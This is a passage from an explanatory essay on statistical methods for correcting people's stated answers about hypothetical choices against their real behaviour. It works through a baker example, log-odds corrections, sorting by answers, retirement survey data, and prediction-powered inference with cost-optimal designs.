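Building questions from real choices creates another difficulty. Suppose a researcher asks many bakers what they would do if their alarm went off half an hour earlier than it does now. Bakers who love the early morning already set early alarms, so they are asked about the earliest times. Comparing their answers with other bakers' would make early alarms seem less of a burden than they are. Guevara and Hess (2019) compared two corrections for this problem and found that the control function, which adds to the model an estimate of the hidden influences on the original choice,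 was more robust and easier to apply.

### Real and imagined trips by the same person

Another way to deal with hidden differences is to compare each person only with themselves. Englin and Cameron did this in *Augmenting travel cost models with contingent behavior data*, which combined the number of fishing trips anglers actually made with the number they said they would make at other travel costs.

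Economists often treat the cost of getting to a lake as its price, and infer how much people value it from how visits fall as the cost rises. But keen anglers may choose to live near the water. They then have low travel costs and make many trips, which makes cost seem more important than it is. In a hypothetical question the researcher sets the cost, so it has nothing to do with how keen the angler is. A simple version of the model is

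log(expected trips) = a + b × cost + d × H

where a is a separate constant for each person, b is the effect of cost, and H is 1 for an imagined season and 0 for a real one. Anything permanent about the person is part of a, and it cancels when the researcher compares that person's own numbers.

Suppose Rosa baked on 20 mornings last month, when the ingredients for a loaf cost £1. She says that next month she would bake on 22 mornings at that price, and on 11 if the ingredients cost £3. If the two months are alike apart from any change in price, her first answer is 10% too high. If her second answer is too high by the same proportion, she would bake on 10 mornings at £3.

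The second condition is the more doubtful one. For example, climbers at Hueco Tanks predicted far more trips after the closures than they made, and a correction based on an ordinary season might not have removed the error. Englin and Cameron used a convenience sample of fishing data to illustrate the method, not to establish how accurate such forecasts are.

### Correcting Rosa's 70%

If Rosa reports chances instead of answering yes or no, an observer can apply a scale and a constant by hand. Suppose she bakes on 95% of ordinary days and 60% of rainy days, but says 99% and 80%. She also says there is a 70% chance that she would bake if bread were free.

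The respondent overstates by 4 percentage points on ordinary days and 20 on rainy ones. Part of the difference arises because nobody can report more than 100%. Converting each percentage to a proportion p and then to log-odds, log [p / (1 − p)], removes that ceiling.

| Circumstances | She bakes | She says | Log-odds of baking | Log-odds of her answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 95% | 99% | 2.94 | 4.60 |
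| Rainy day | 60% | 80% | 0.41 | 1.39 |
| Free bread | unknown | 70% | unknown | 0.85 |

Between rainy and ordinary days, the log-odds of baking rise by 2.54 and those of her answers by 3.21. The slope is therefore about 1.26, and the line through the two points is

log-odds of her answer = 0.87 + 1.26 × log-odds of baking

In the pooled model, the slope of 1.26 is μ and the shift of 0.87 is μc. Working backwards from 70%, which has log-odds of 0.85, gives log-odds of (0.85 − 0.87) / 1.26, or about −0.02. This corresponds to a chance of almost exactly 50%.

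The observer needs both ordinary and rainy days. If the observer used only ordinary days and assumed that Rosa's answers are only shifted upwards, the corrected figure would be 31%. With only rainy days, it would be 47%.

Even with both, the result is unreliable. If the observer has seen only 20 rainy mornings and Rosa baked on 12, her true rate could easily be 40% or 80%, which would make the corrected chance for free bread about 28% or 75%. Rounding also affects the result. If she said "95%" for ordinary days because she rounds to the nearest 5, the correction would give 38%. A straight line also fits any two points, so the observer would need a third familiar circumstance, such as mornings after a late night, to check whether a line is suitable.

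More observations of rain would help with the first problem, but they could not show that Rosa's answers about free bread are distorted in the same way as her answers about rain. She remembers rainy mornings but has to imagine free bread. She may also feel that a question about free bread, unlike one about rain, tests whether she is a real baker. If the shift were twice as large for free bread, the corrected figure would be 33%. If her answers about free bread were accurate, it would be 70%, and her record is compatible with both figures. Whitehead's correction for hurricanes, described earlier, relied on a similar assumption, but at least his respondents had recently lived through a hurricane.

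### Learning one reward function from both

Corrected percentages predict what Rosa would do but don't explain why. In the terms of inverse reinforcement learning, the observer can instead look for a reward function that accounts for both her mornings and her answers:

P(r | record, answers) ∝ P(r) × Π P(action | r, k₁) × Π P(answer | r, k₂)

Here r is a candidate reward function and P(r) is its prior probability. The scale parameters k₁ and k₂ set how strongly her actions and her answers, respectively, respond to differences in value. The result is a joint posterior.

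For each candidate reward, the observer works out the best behaviour in Rosa's real kitchen and in the imagined one. Her actions depend on what baking leads to in the real kitchen, and her answers depend on what it would lead to in the imagined one, so her answers can distinguish between rewards that fit her observed actions equally well.

The result depends heavily on k₁ and k₂. Suppose that with free bread, baking would be worth 2 more than staying in bed if Rosa enjoys baking, and 2 less if she only wants to eat. The observer initially thinks these two motives are equally likely. Rosa says five times that she would still bake. Then a neighbour leaves a good loaf one morning, and she stays in bed.

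In the standard model of noisy choice, each of her five yes answers adds 2k₂ to the log-odds that she enjoys baking, and the morning in bed subtracts 2k₁. If both scale parameters are 1, the total is 5 × 2 − 2 = 8, so the observer is more than 99.9% sure. If k₂ is really 0.2, the total is 5 × 0.4 − 2 = 0 and the chance is still 50%. An observer who wrongly trusted her answers as much as her actions would become almost certain when the evidence was evenly balanced. An observer who set k₂ too low when her answers were good would ignore most of the information in them.

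Choosing the right amount of noise doesn't correct for bias. If Rosa says yes out of pride every time, fifty yeses would far outweigh the morning in bed, even with k₂ at 0.2. The observer also needs a constant for her readiness to say yes, as in the pooled choice model, and has to allow for errors that repeat across answers.

Computer scientists have combined demonstrations with people's comparisons of short clips for several years. The best-known early case is Ibarz and colleagues' 2018 work on Atari games, which produced the program that stood at the top of a ladder in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The program treated a means as an end even though it was trained on both kinds of data. People compared clips from the same game they had demonstrated, so their judgements could not show whether they would still care about the ladder if it led nowhere. A joint posterior also has to account for people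 judging a clip partly by what they expect to follow it, a problem Marklund and colleagues describe.

In Merker and colleagues' robot experiment, described in the previous section, new demonstrations helped only when the program gave them extra weight. But all the demonstrations were real movements, so the experiment didn't test how to weigh people's answers against their actions.

### Using answers to sort people

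All these methods treat an answer as a distorted forecast. Méango and colleagues instead use the answer to find out what type of person gave it, then base their forecast on what people of that type actually did.

Suppose half of all home bakers are keen and half are reluctant. Researchers ask everyone about free bread before any of them get it. Some are later offered free bread, perhaps by a relative who owns a bakery, and reluctant bakers are more likely to accept.

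| Type | Share of all bakers | Share of those with free bread | Stated chance of baking | Share who bake with free bread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen | 50% | 20% | 90% | 70% |
| Reluctant | 50% | 80% | 60% | 20% |

On average, bakers say there is a 75% chance that they would carry on. Among those who have free bread, only 30% do. As estimates of what would happen if everyone got free bread, 75% is too high because people exaggerate, and 30% is too low because reluctant bakers are over-represented among those who have it. Averaging the actual rates for keen and reluctant bakers, with equal weight on each, gives 45%.

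The general formula is

E[D(x)] = ∫ E[D | X = x, P = p] dF(p)

where D is 1 if the person acts and 0 if not, X is the environment they are really in, and P is the set of chances they reported. For each possible set of answers p, the researcher finds the share who act among people in environment x, then averages over how common those answers are in the whole population, F(p).

People can exaggerate by any amount, as long as different types still give different answers. If reluctant bakers also said 90% out of pride, the researcher couldn't tell them from keen ones and the method would fail. Among people who give the same answers, who gets free bread must be unrelated to how they would respond to it. Each type must also include some people who get free bread. If no keen baker had ever received any, the researcher couldn't observe how keen bakers behave when they have it.

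### When nobody can link the answers to the actions

Surveys and records of behaviour often cover different people. Researchers sometimes arrange this on purpose, so that asking doesn't change what people do. In the example, they would know from the survey how common each answer is in each group, and from the records that 30% of bakers with free bread still bake, but they wouldn't know which ones.

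The survey answers can still limit the possibilities. At one extreme, all the bakers who carry on are reluctant, so 37.5% of reluctant bakers and no keen ones carry on, for an average of about 19%. At the other extreme, every keen baker carries on, along with 12.5% of the reluctant, for an average of about 56%. Without any survey, the range would be far wider. If a tenth of all bakers have free bread, the records cover only that tenth, so the average could be anywhere from 3% to 93%.

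The lower extreme is hard to believe because it means people who reported a higher chance of baking were less likely to bake. If the researchers assume that keen bakers carry on at least as often as reluctant ones, the range narrows to between 30% and 56%. Méango and colleagues derive general versions of these bounds and show how such assumptions tighten them. They can also use characteristics that both sources record, such as sex, or a variable that affects which environment people end up in but not what they do there.

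Rough answers are a more serious problem than unlinked ones. Méango and colleagues prove that if a survey offers only ranges such as "60–80%", then without further assumptions the answers add almost nothing to what researchers can learn from behaviour alone, even if they can link every answer to an action. Within a range, the people with free bread might all be near 60% and the others near 80%, so the behaviour of the first group may reveal nothing about the second. The exception is a range in which everyone with free bread makes the same choice.

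Many people round their answers, which has the same effect. So in practice a researcher has to assume either that rounded answers still separate people well enough, or that people who report higher chances are at least as likely to act. Under the second assumption, the behaviour of people in neighbouring ranges sets limits on what the others would do.

### Poor health and leaving work

Méango and colleagues tried the method on the Health and Retirement Study, which surveys about 20,000 older Americans every two years. In 2016 it asked a random group of people under 65 how likely they were to be working in two years if their health was good, and how likely if it was poor. In 2018 it recorded their actual health and whether they were working. The researchers studied 6,982 people aged 50 to 65 who were in the labour force in 2016, of whom 1,090 had answered the hypothetical questions.

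The table shows the estimated chance of being out of work in 2018. "Poor health" means health that people rated as fair or poor.

| Source | In good health | In poor health | Effect of poor health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers taken literally | 14.3% | 38.5% | 24.2 points |
| Actual choices | 15.2% | 31.0% | 15.8 points |
| Actual choices, with people sorted by their answers | 17.6% | 31.3% | 13.8 points |

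People expected poor health to push them out of work much more often than it seems to have. Their forecasts for good health were nearly right, so almost all the error was in their forecasts for poor health. In Fitzgerald's terms, they predicted the level accurately but not the effect, the reverse of the result in the Swiss citizenship survey. Subtracting one prediction from another, as suggested for Rosa, wouldn't have removed this error.

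There was good reason to sort people by their answers, because part of the gap in employment existed before the illness. Among those who would be in poor health in 2018, 15% were already out of work in 2016, compared with 7% of the others. They had also reported a 5 to 7 point lower chance of working, whatever state of health the question described. But sorting lowered the estimated effect of poor health by only two points, and the sorted estimate has a margin of error of about eight points.

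Méango and colleagues conclude that hypothetical bias was a bigger problem in these data than hidden differences between healthy and unhealthy people. They add that this conclusion depends on the answers capturing the differences that matter, and that the similarity of the two lower estimates doesn't prove they did, because the estimates would also have been similar if the answers had missed those differences entirely. The record of health is also a problem, because people rated their own health at the same time as they reported whether they were working, and someone who has just lost a job may rate it lower. People may also have imagined worse health than they later called "fair".

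The difference between answers and actions was largest near retirement. People aged 60 to 65 gave answers implying an effect of 24.9 points, while their actual choices implied 10.8. For people aged 50 to 59, the figures were 24.0 and 18.2.

These two age groups provide a rough test of the log-odds correction. Between good and poor health, the younger group's average answers moved about 1.3 times as far as their behaviour on the log-odds scale. The older group's moved about 2.1 times as far, so the distortion differed between the groups. A correction fitted to the younger group would lower the older group's forecast for poor health from 54% out of work to 44%. The estimate from their actual choices was 36%, and sorting by answers gave 43%, with a margin of error of 17 points. The correction moved the forecast in the right direction, but it is unclear from these data whether it moved it far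 enough.

The researchers also repeated the analysis as if they could not link answers to actions. Using only sex as a common characteristic, they put the effect of poor health between about 4 and 23 points. This is not much wider than the linked data's range of roughly 6 to 22 points, partly because the unlinked analysis could use the behaviour of thousands of people who never answered the hypothetical questions. They describe the unlinked results as exploratory because their theory for the margins of error covers only the simplest version of the bounds.

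### What each method assumes about saying and doing

| Method | Assumed link between answers and actions | How it could go wrong for free bread |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled choice model | The same relative weights, with a different constant and scale | Rosa exaggerates how little free bread would matter to her |
| Real and imagined counts from each person | The same proportional exaggeration in every imagined case | She is accurate about ordinary months but not about free bread |
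| Log-odds correction | The same shift and slope in familiar and new environments | She remembers rain but has to imagine free bread |
| Joint posterior over rewards | The same reward function, with known noise in each source | Pride makes her say yes every time |
| Sorting people by their answers | Different types of people give different answers | Reluctant bakers answer like keen ones |

Sorting assumes the least about Rosa's accuracy. It can work even if every baker is badly wrong, as long as they are wrong in distinguishable ways. But it needs other people who already have free bread, and it predicts only what bakers like Rosa do on average. The other methods can forecast behaviour in an environment nobody has lived in by assuming that errors in familiar situations carry over to the new one. An observer can test that assumption only if somebody actually gets the bread.

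## Correcting many answers with a few real changes

Delivering bread to a thousand homes would be expensive, but a researcher might be able to afford fifty. The researcher can ask everyone whether they would still bake, deliver bread to a few of them chosen at random, and measure how far those few depart from their answers. The average departure then corrects the answers of everyone else:

estimate = average answer + average of (behaviour − answer) in the tested group

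Suppose a researcher asks 1,050 home bakers whether they would still be baking after three months of free bread, and scores a yes as 1 and a no as 0. A computer picks 50 of them to get the bread. Of the other 1,000, 80% said yes. Of the 50, 42 had said yes. Three months later, 30 of those 42 are still baking, and none of the 8 who said no are.

In the tested group, 84% said yes and 60% persisted, so the answers overstated persistence by 24 points. Subtracting 24 points from 80% gives a corrected estimate of 56%. This is lower than the 60% who persisted because, by chance, a slightly higher share of the 50 said yes than of the rest.

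If N people only answer and n others are tested, the variance of the estimate is

Var(answer) / N + Var(behaviour − answer) / n

Here the variance is 0.16/1,000 + 0.182/50, or about 0.0038, which gives a standard error of 6.2 percentage points. The 50 deliveries alone would give a standard error of 6.9 points. About 96% of the variance comes from the 50 deliveries and the rest from the 1,000 answers.

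The estimate is right on average, however bad the answers are, because the computer chose the 50 bakers at random. If the bread went to volunteers, their errors might differ from everyone else's. The tested bakers must also answer before the bread arrives, so the 56% describes bakers who have been asked, and it may not hold for other bakers if asking changes what they do.

### Double sampling and prediction-powered inference

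Survey statisticians call this design double sampling, or two-phase sampling. A large first sample supplies information that is easy to collect, and a smaller one supplies the measurement that is harder to collect. Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published the estimator in 1976 under the name "difference estimator".

The method became popular in machine learning much later, through *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023), which comb 
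ines a few real measurements with many predictions from a machine-learning system. It covers regression coefficients and quantiles as well as averages. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that for an average, the new formula is identical to the 1976 one. The formula doesn't require the predictions to come from a machine, so it also works with people's predictions about themselves.

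The original version can do harm. If the bakers had answered by tossing a coin, the estimate would still be right on average, but its standard error would rise to about 10 points. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore gave the predictions an adjustable weight λ:

estimate = average behaviour in the tested group + λ × (average answer of the others − average answer in the tested group)

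With λ = 0 the answers have no effect, and with λ = 1 the result is the original estimator. The best λ is the covariance of behaviour and answer divided by the variance of the answers, reduced slightly when N is limited. According to Mozer, survey statisticians already had this version too, as the generalised regression estimator.

For the bakers, the best weight is about 0.68, so the estimate becomes 60 − 0.68 × 4, or about 57%, with a standard error of 5.9 points. Sorting the bakers by their answers, as Méango and colleagues do, gives almost the same figure. Of those who said yes, 30 of 42 (71%) persisted, and none of those who said no did. If 80% of all bakers say yes, then 71% of 80%, or 57%, should persist.

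The researcher has to estimate the weight from the same few people whose behaviour supplies the correction. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated in *No Free Lunch* that, for measurements that follow a bell curve, a weight estimated this way improves on using the tested group alone only if the correlation between prediction and outcome exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of tests. The threshold is 0.14 for 50 tests and 0.35 for ten. They also found that using the same data for both purposes tends to make the margin of error look too small. One remedy is to split the tested group in two, use each half to set the weight for the other, and average the results.

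### The cap on what answers can add

Let r be the correlation between answer and behaviour. With the best weight and an unlimited supply of answers, the variance is

Var(behaviour) × (1 − r²) / n

The answers can therefore make n real changes as informative as at most n / (1 − r²) real changes without them. Among the 50 bakers, r is 0.53 and r² is 0.286, so the multiplier is at most 1.4 and the 50 deliveries can match at most 70. With 1,000 answers they already match about 69, so asking another million bakers would add the equivalent of roughly one more delivery.

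More answers give a more exact estimate of the share of bakers who say yes, but only the deliveries provide evidence about how many of those bakers will still be baking in three months. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026), 1 − r² limits how much predictions can help when the weighted estimator makes the best possible use of them. The estimator does this when the answer and the behaviour are both yes or no, as they are here, so a cleverer formula wouldn't help.

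Real correlations may be no higher than this invented one. The figures in the fertility survey that Manski cites imply an r of about 0.56 between women's intentions and whether they had another child, which gives a cap of 1.46. Software predictions have done worse. In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, Wei and Zhu (2026) used predictions based on people's social and economic characteristics to try to get more precise estimates of 83 opinions and health outcomes in two American surveys. Models trained on survey data increased the effective sample size for estimating averages by about 7 to 12%, and language models added less.

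A researcher can raise the cap by asking a better question. If the 42 people who said yes had given percentages instead, and those who later stopped had given lower percentages than the rest, r would have been higher.

The researcher can also use the answers to decide who gets the bread. The cap then no longer applies, because it assumes that people are selected without regard to their answers. Mozer points to a rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, under which researchers take more of the expensive measurements where the errors vary most. In the example, all the errors came from people who said yes. If people who say no really never persist, giving all 50 deliveries to those who said yes would lower the standard error from 5.9 points to about 5.2. But eight people who said no are too few to be sure of that, so a careful researcher would still deliver to some of them.

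### Choosing between asking and changing

A researcher with a fixed budget has to decide whether to ask people at all and, if so, how many of them to test. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) solves a version of this problem for developers who can pay for cheap, unreliable ratings or expensive, reliable ones. Its basic rule compares the average squared error of the cheap ratings with the variance of the expensive ones. By this rule, the bakers' raw answers are not worth collecting at any price, because the two quantities are equal (both 0.24).

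That is too pessimistic, since much of the error is a shared tendency to say yes, which the researcher can remove by scoring each yes as 0.71 instead of 1. After such rescaling, the same formulas give a rule that depends only on r and the two costs. Let a be the cost of an answer, c the cost of a real change, and s = √(1 − r²). Asking is worthwhile if

c / a > (1 + s) / (1 − s)

and the best share of those asked to test is then

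(s / r) × √(a / c)

| r | Each real change is worth at most | Ask if a change costs more than | Share to test if a change costs 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 changes | 42 answers | 32% |
| 0.5 | 1.3 changes | 14 answers | 17% |
| 0.7 | 2.0 changes | 6 answers | 10% |
| 0.9 | 5.3 changes | 2.5 answers | 5% |

For the bakers, asking questions is worthwhile only if a delivery costs more than about 12 times as much as an answer. Suppose an answer costs £2, three months of bread for one home costs £200 and the budget is £10,000. Spending it all on bread would cover 50 homes and give a standard error of 6.9 points. Under the rule, the researcher would instead ask 297 bakers and deliver to 47 of them, which lowers the standard error to 6.2 points. The example's split of 1,050 answers and 50 deliveries would be best only if a delivery cost about 1,100 times as much as an answer.

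*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), a paper on scoring language models, gives a way to check a design that is already under way. When the budget is split in the best way, the share of the variance that comes from the correction equals the share of the budget spent on expensive measurements. In the £10,000 design, both are 94%. In the paper's own study, the researchers bought expensive labels for 5% of the items, although the most precise design would have used about 17%, because they accepted some loss of precision to save money.

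*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends this kind of calculation to several sources with different costs. For example, a researcher might also ask each baker's family, if the family's errors differ from the baker's.

The rule's weakness is that nobody knows r before testing. Even after 50 deliveries, the true correlation could easily be 0.3, which would put the break-even point at 42 answers, or 0.7, which would put it at 6. If a change costs hundreds of times as much as an answer, asking makes sense for any r in that range. If it costs twenty times as much, the researcher could start with a small pilot or just make the changes.

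### When errors differ between groups

A correction that is right on average can be wrong for every group. Suppose half the bakers live in towns and overstate their persistence by 34 points, and half live in villages and overstate it by 14. The average error is 24, as before, and subtracting it from everyone's answers gives the right overall figure. But the estimate for towns is still 10 points too high and the estimate for villages is now 10 points too low, so a comparison between them is off by 20 points.

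Mozer proves that testing more people does not reduce this kind of bias, because it would only give a more precise measurement of the average of 24. The remedy is to correct each group using its own tested members, but this divides the 50 deliveries between the groups and makes each correction less precise.

### Changes that nobody can make

Some changes are impossible, and others cannot be undone or would be wrong to impose. If no group is tested for these reasons, the answers cannot be corrected, and asking more people makes the estimate look more precise without making it more accurate. The 1,000 bakers' answers alone give an estimate of 80% with a standard error of 1.3 points, but the deliveries suggest that the true figure is nearer 57%.

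An irreversible change can still be tested if people would freely accept it. The cost c should then include what they permanently give up, so there will usually be few tests. If a change would be wrong to impose, that objection should not be represented as a high c, because a large enough budget would then allow the test.

A researcher can instead use changes that did take place to learn how answers relate to behaviour. Bernheim, Björkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference from Hypothetical Evaluations*, tested this with snacks. Some participants decided whether to buy each snack at 25 cents and at 75 cents, with real money. Others only judged the same offers hypothetically, and said how they felt about them in several respects. The researchers then acted as if every snack had been sold only at 75 cents. They fitted a model that predicted real purchases at that price from the hypothetical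 responses, then applied it to the responses to the 25-cent offers to estimate how much the price mattered. The estimate was very close to the true effect.

Predicting purchases at 75 cents from responses at 25 cents was less accurate. The responses to expensive snacks had covered most of the range of responses to cheap ones, but the responses to cheap snacks covered less of the range for expensive ones. The method also needs a given response to go with the same behaviour in both conditions. In the baking example, a researcher could extrapolate from half-price bread, or from free bread at weekends, to free bread every day. Extrapolating from free bread to never needing to work again would be much riskier, because few people would feel similarly about the two.

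If no similar change is available, the researcher can at least report how large an error would change the conclusion. If 80% say they would persist, the claim that most people would persist is still true as long as the answers overstate persistence by less than 30 points. An overstatement of 24 points, like the bakers', would not change the conclusion, but an error as large as the one among the climbers at Hueco Tanks might.

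### When there is only one Rosa

The correction relies on delivering bread to a random sample of people, which one person can't provide, so an observer who cares only about Rosa has to use other people's errors to estimate hers. If she says yes and resembles the 42 bakers who said yes, the chance that she would persist is about 71%, with a margin of error of about 14 points. Delivering bread to more people would shrink that margin, but it wouldn't bring the estimate closer to 0 or 100%, because some bakers who give Rosa's answer persist and others don't.

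Knowing more about Rosa would help if it helped tell those two kinds of baker apart. The observer could look only at bakers who said yes and were very sure, or at those who said yes and have young children. But each restriction leaves fewer tested bakers to learn from, and Rosa may differ from all of them in some way nobody recorded.

The observer could instead use Rosa's errors about other things. Bernheim and colleagues use the decision as their unit of analysis, so they fit their model to many snacks instead of many people. For one person, the observer could ask Rosa about 40 small changes, such as the loan of a bread machine or a week of free jam, and carry out eight of them, chosen at random. The observer could then use those eight to estimate how much she overstates her persistence across the 40. As with the correction based on rainy mornings, the observer would have to assume that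 she overstates it equally for free bread. Eight tests are also so few that, by Mani and colleagues' bell-curve formula, adding her answers would improve on the tests alone only if r were above 0.41.

If the observer can afford to deliver bread to Rosa, other people's errors can help decide whether to do so. None of the bakers who said they would not carry on did so, and in the purchase experiments described earlier, nobody who said they would not buy went on to buy. If Rosa says she would stop, a delivery will probably just confirm it. If she says she would carry on, there is still more than a one in four chance that she would stop, so the bread is worth buying.
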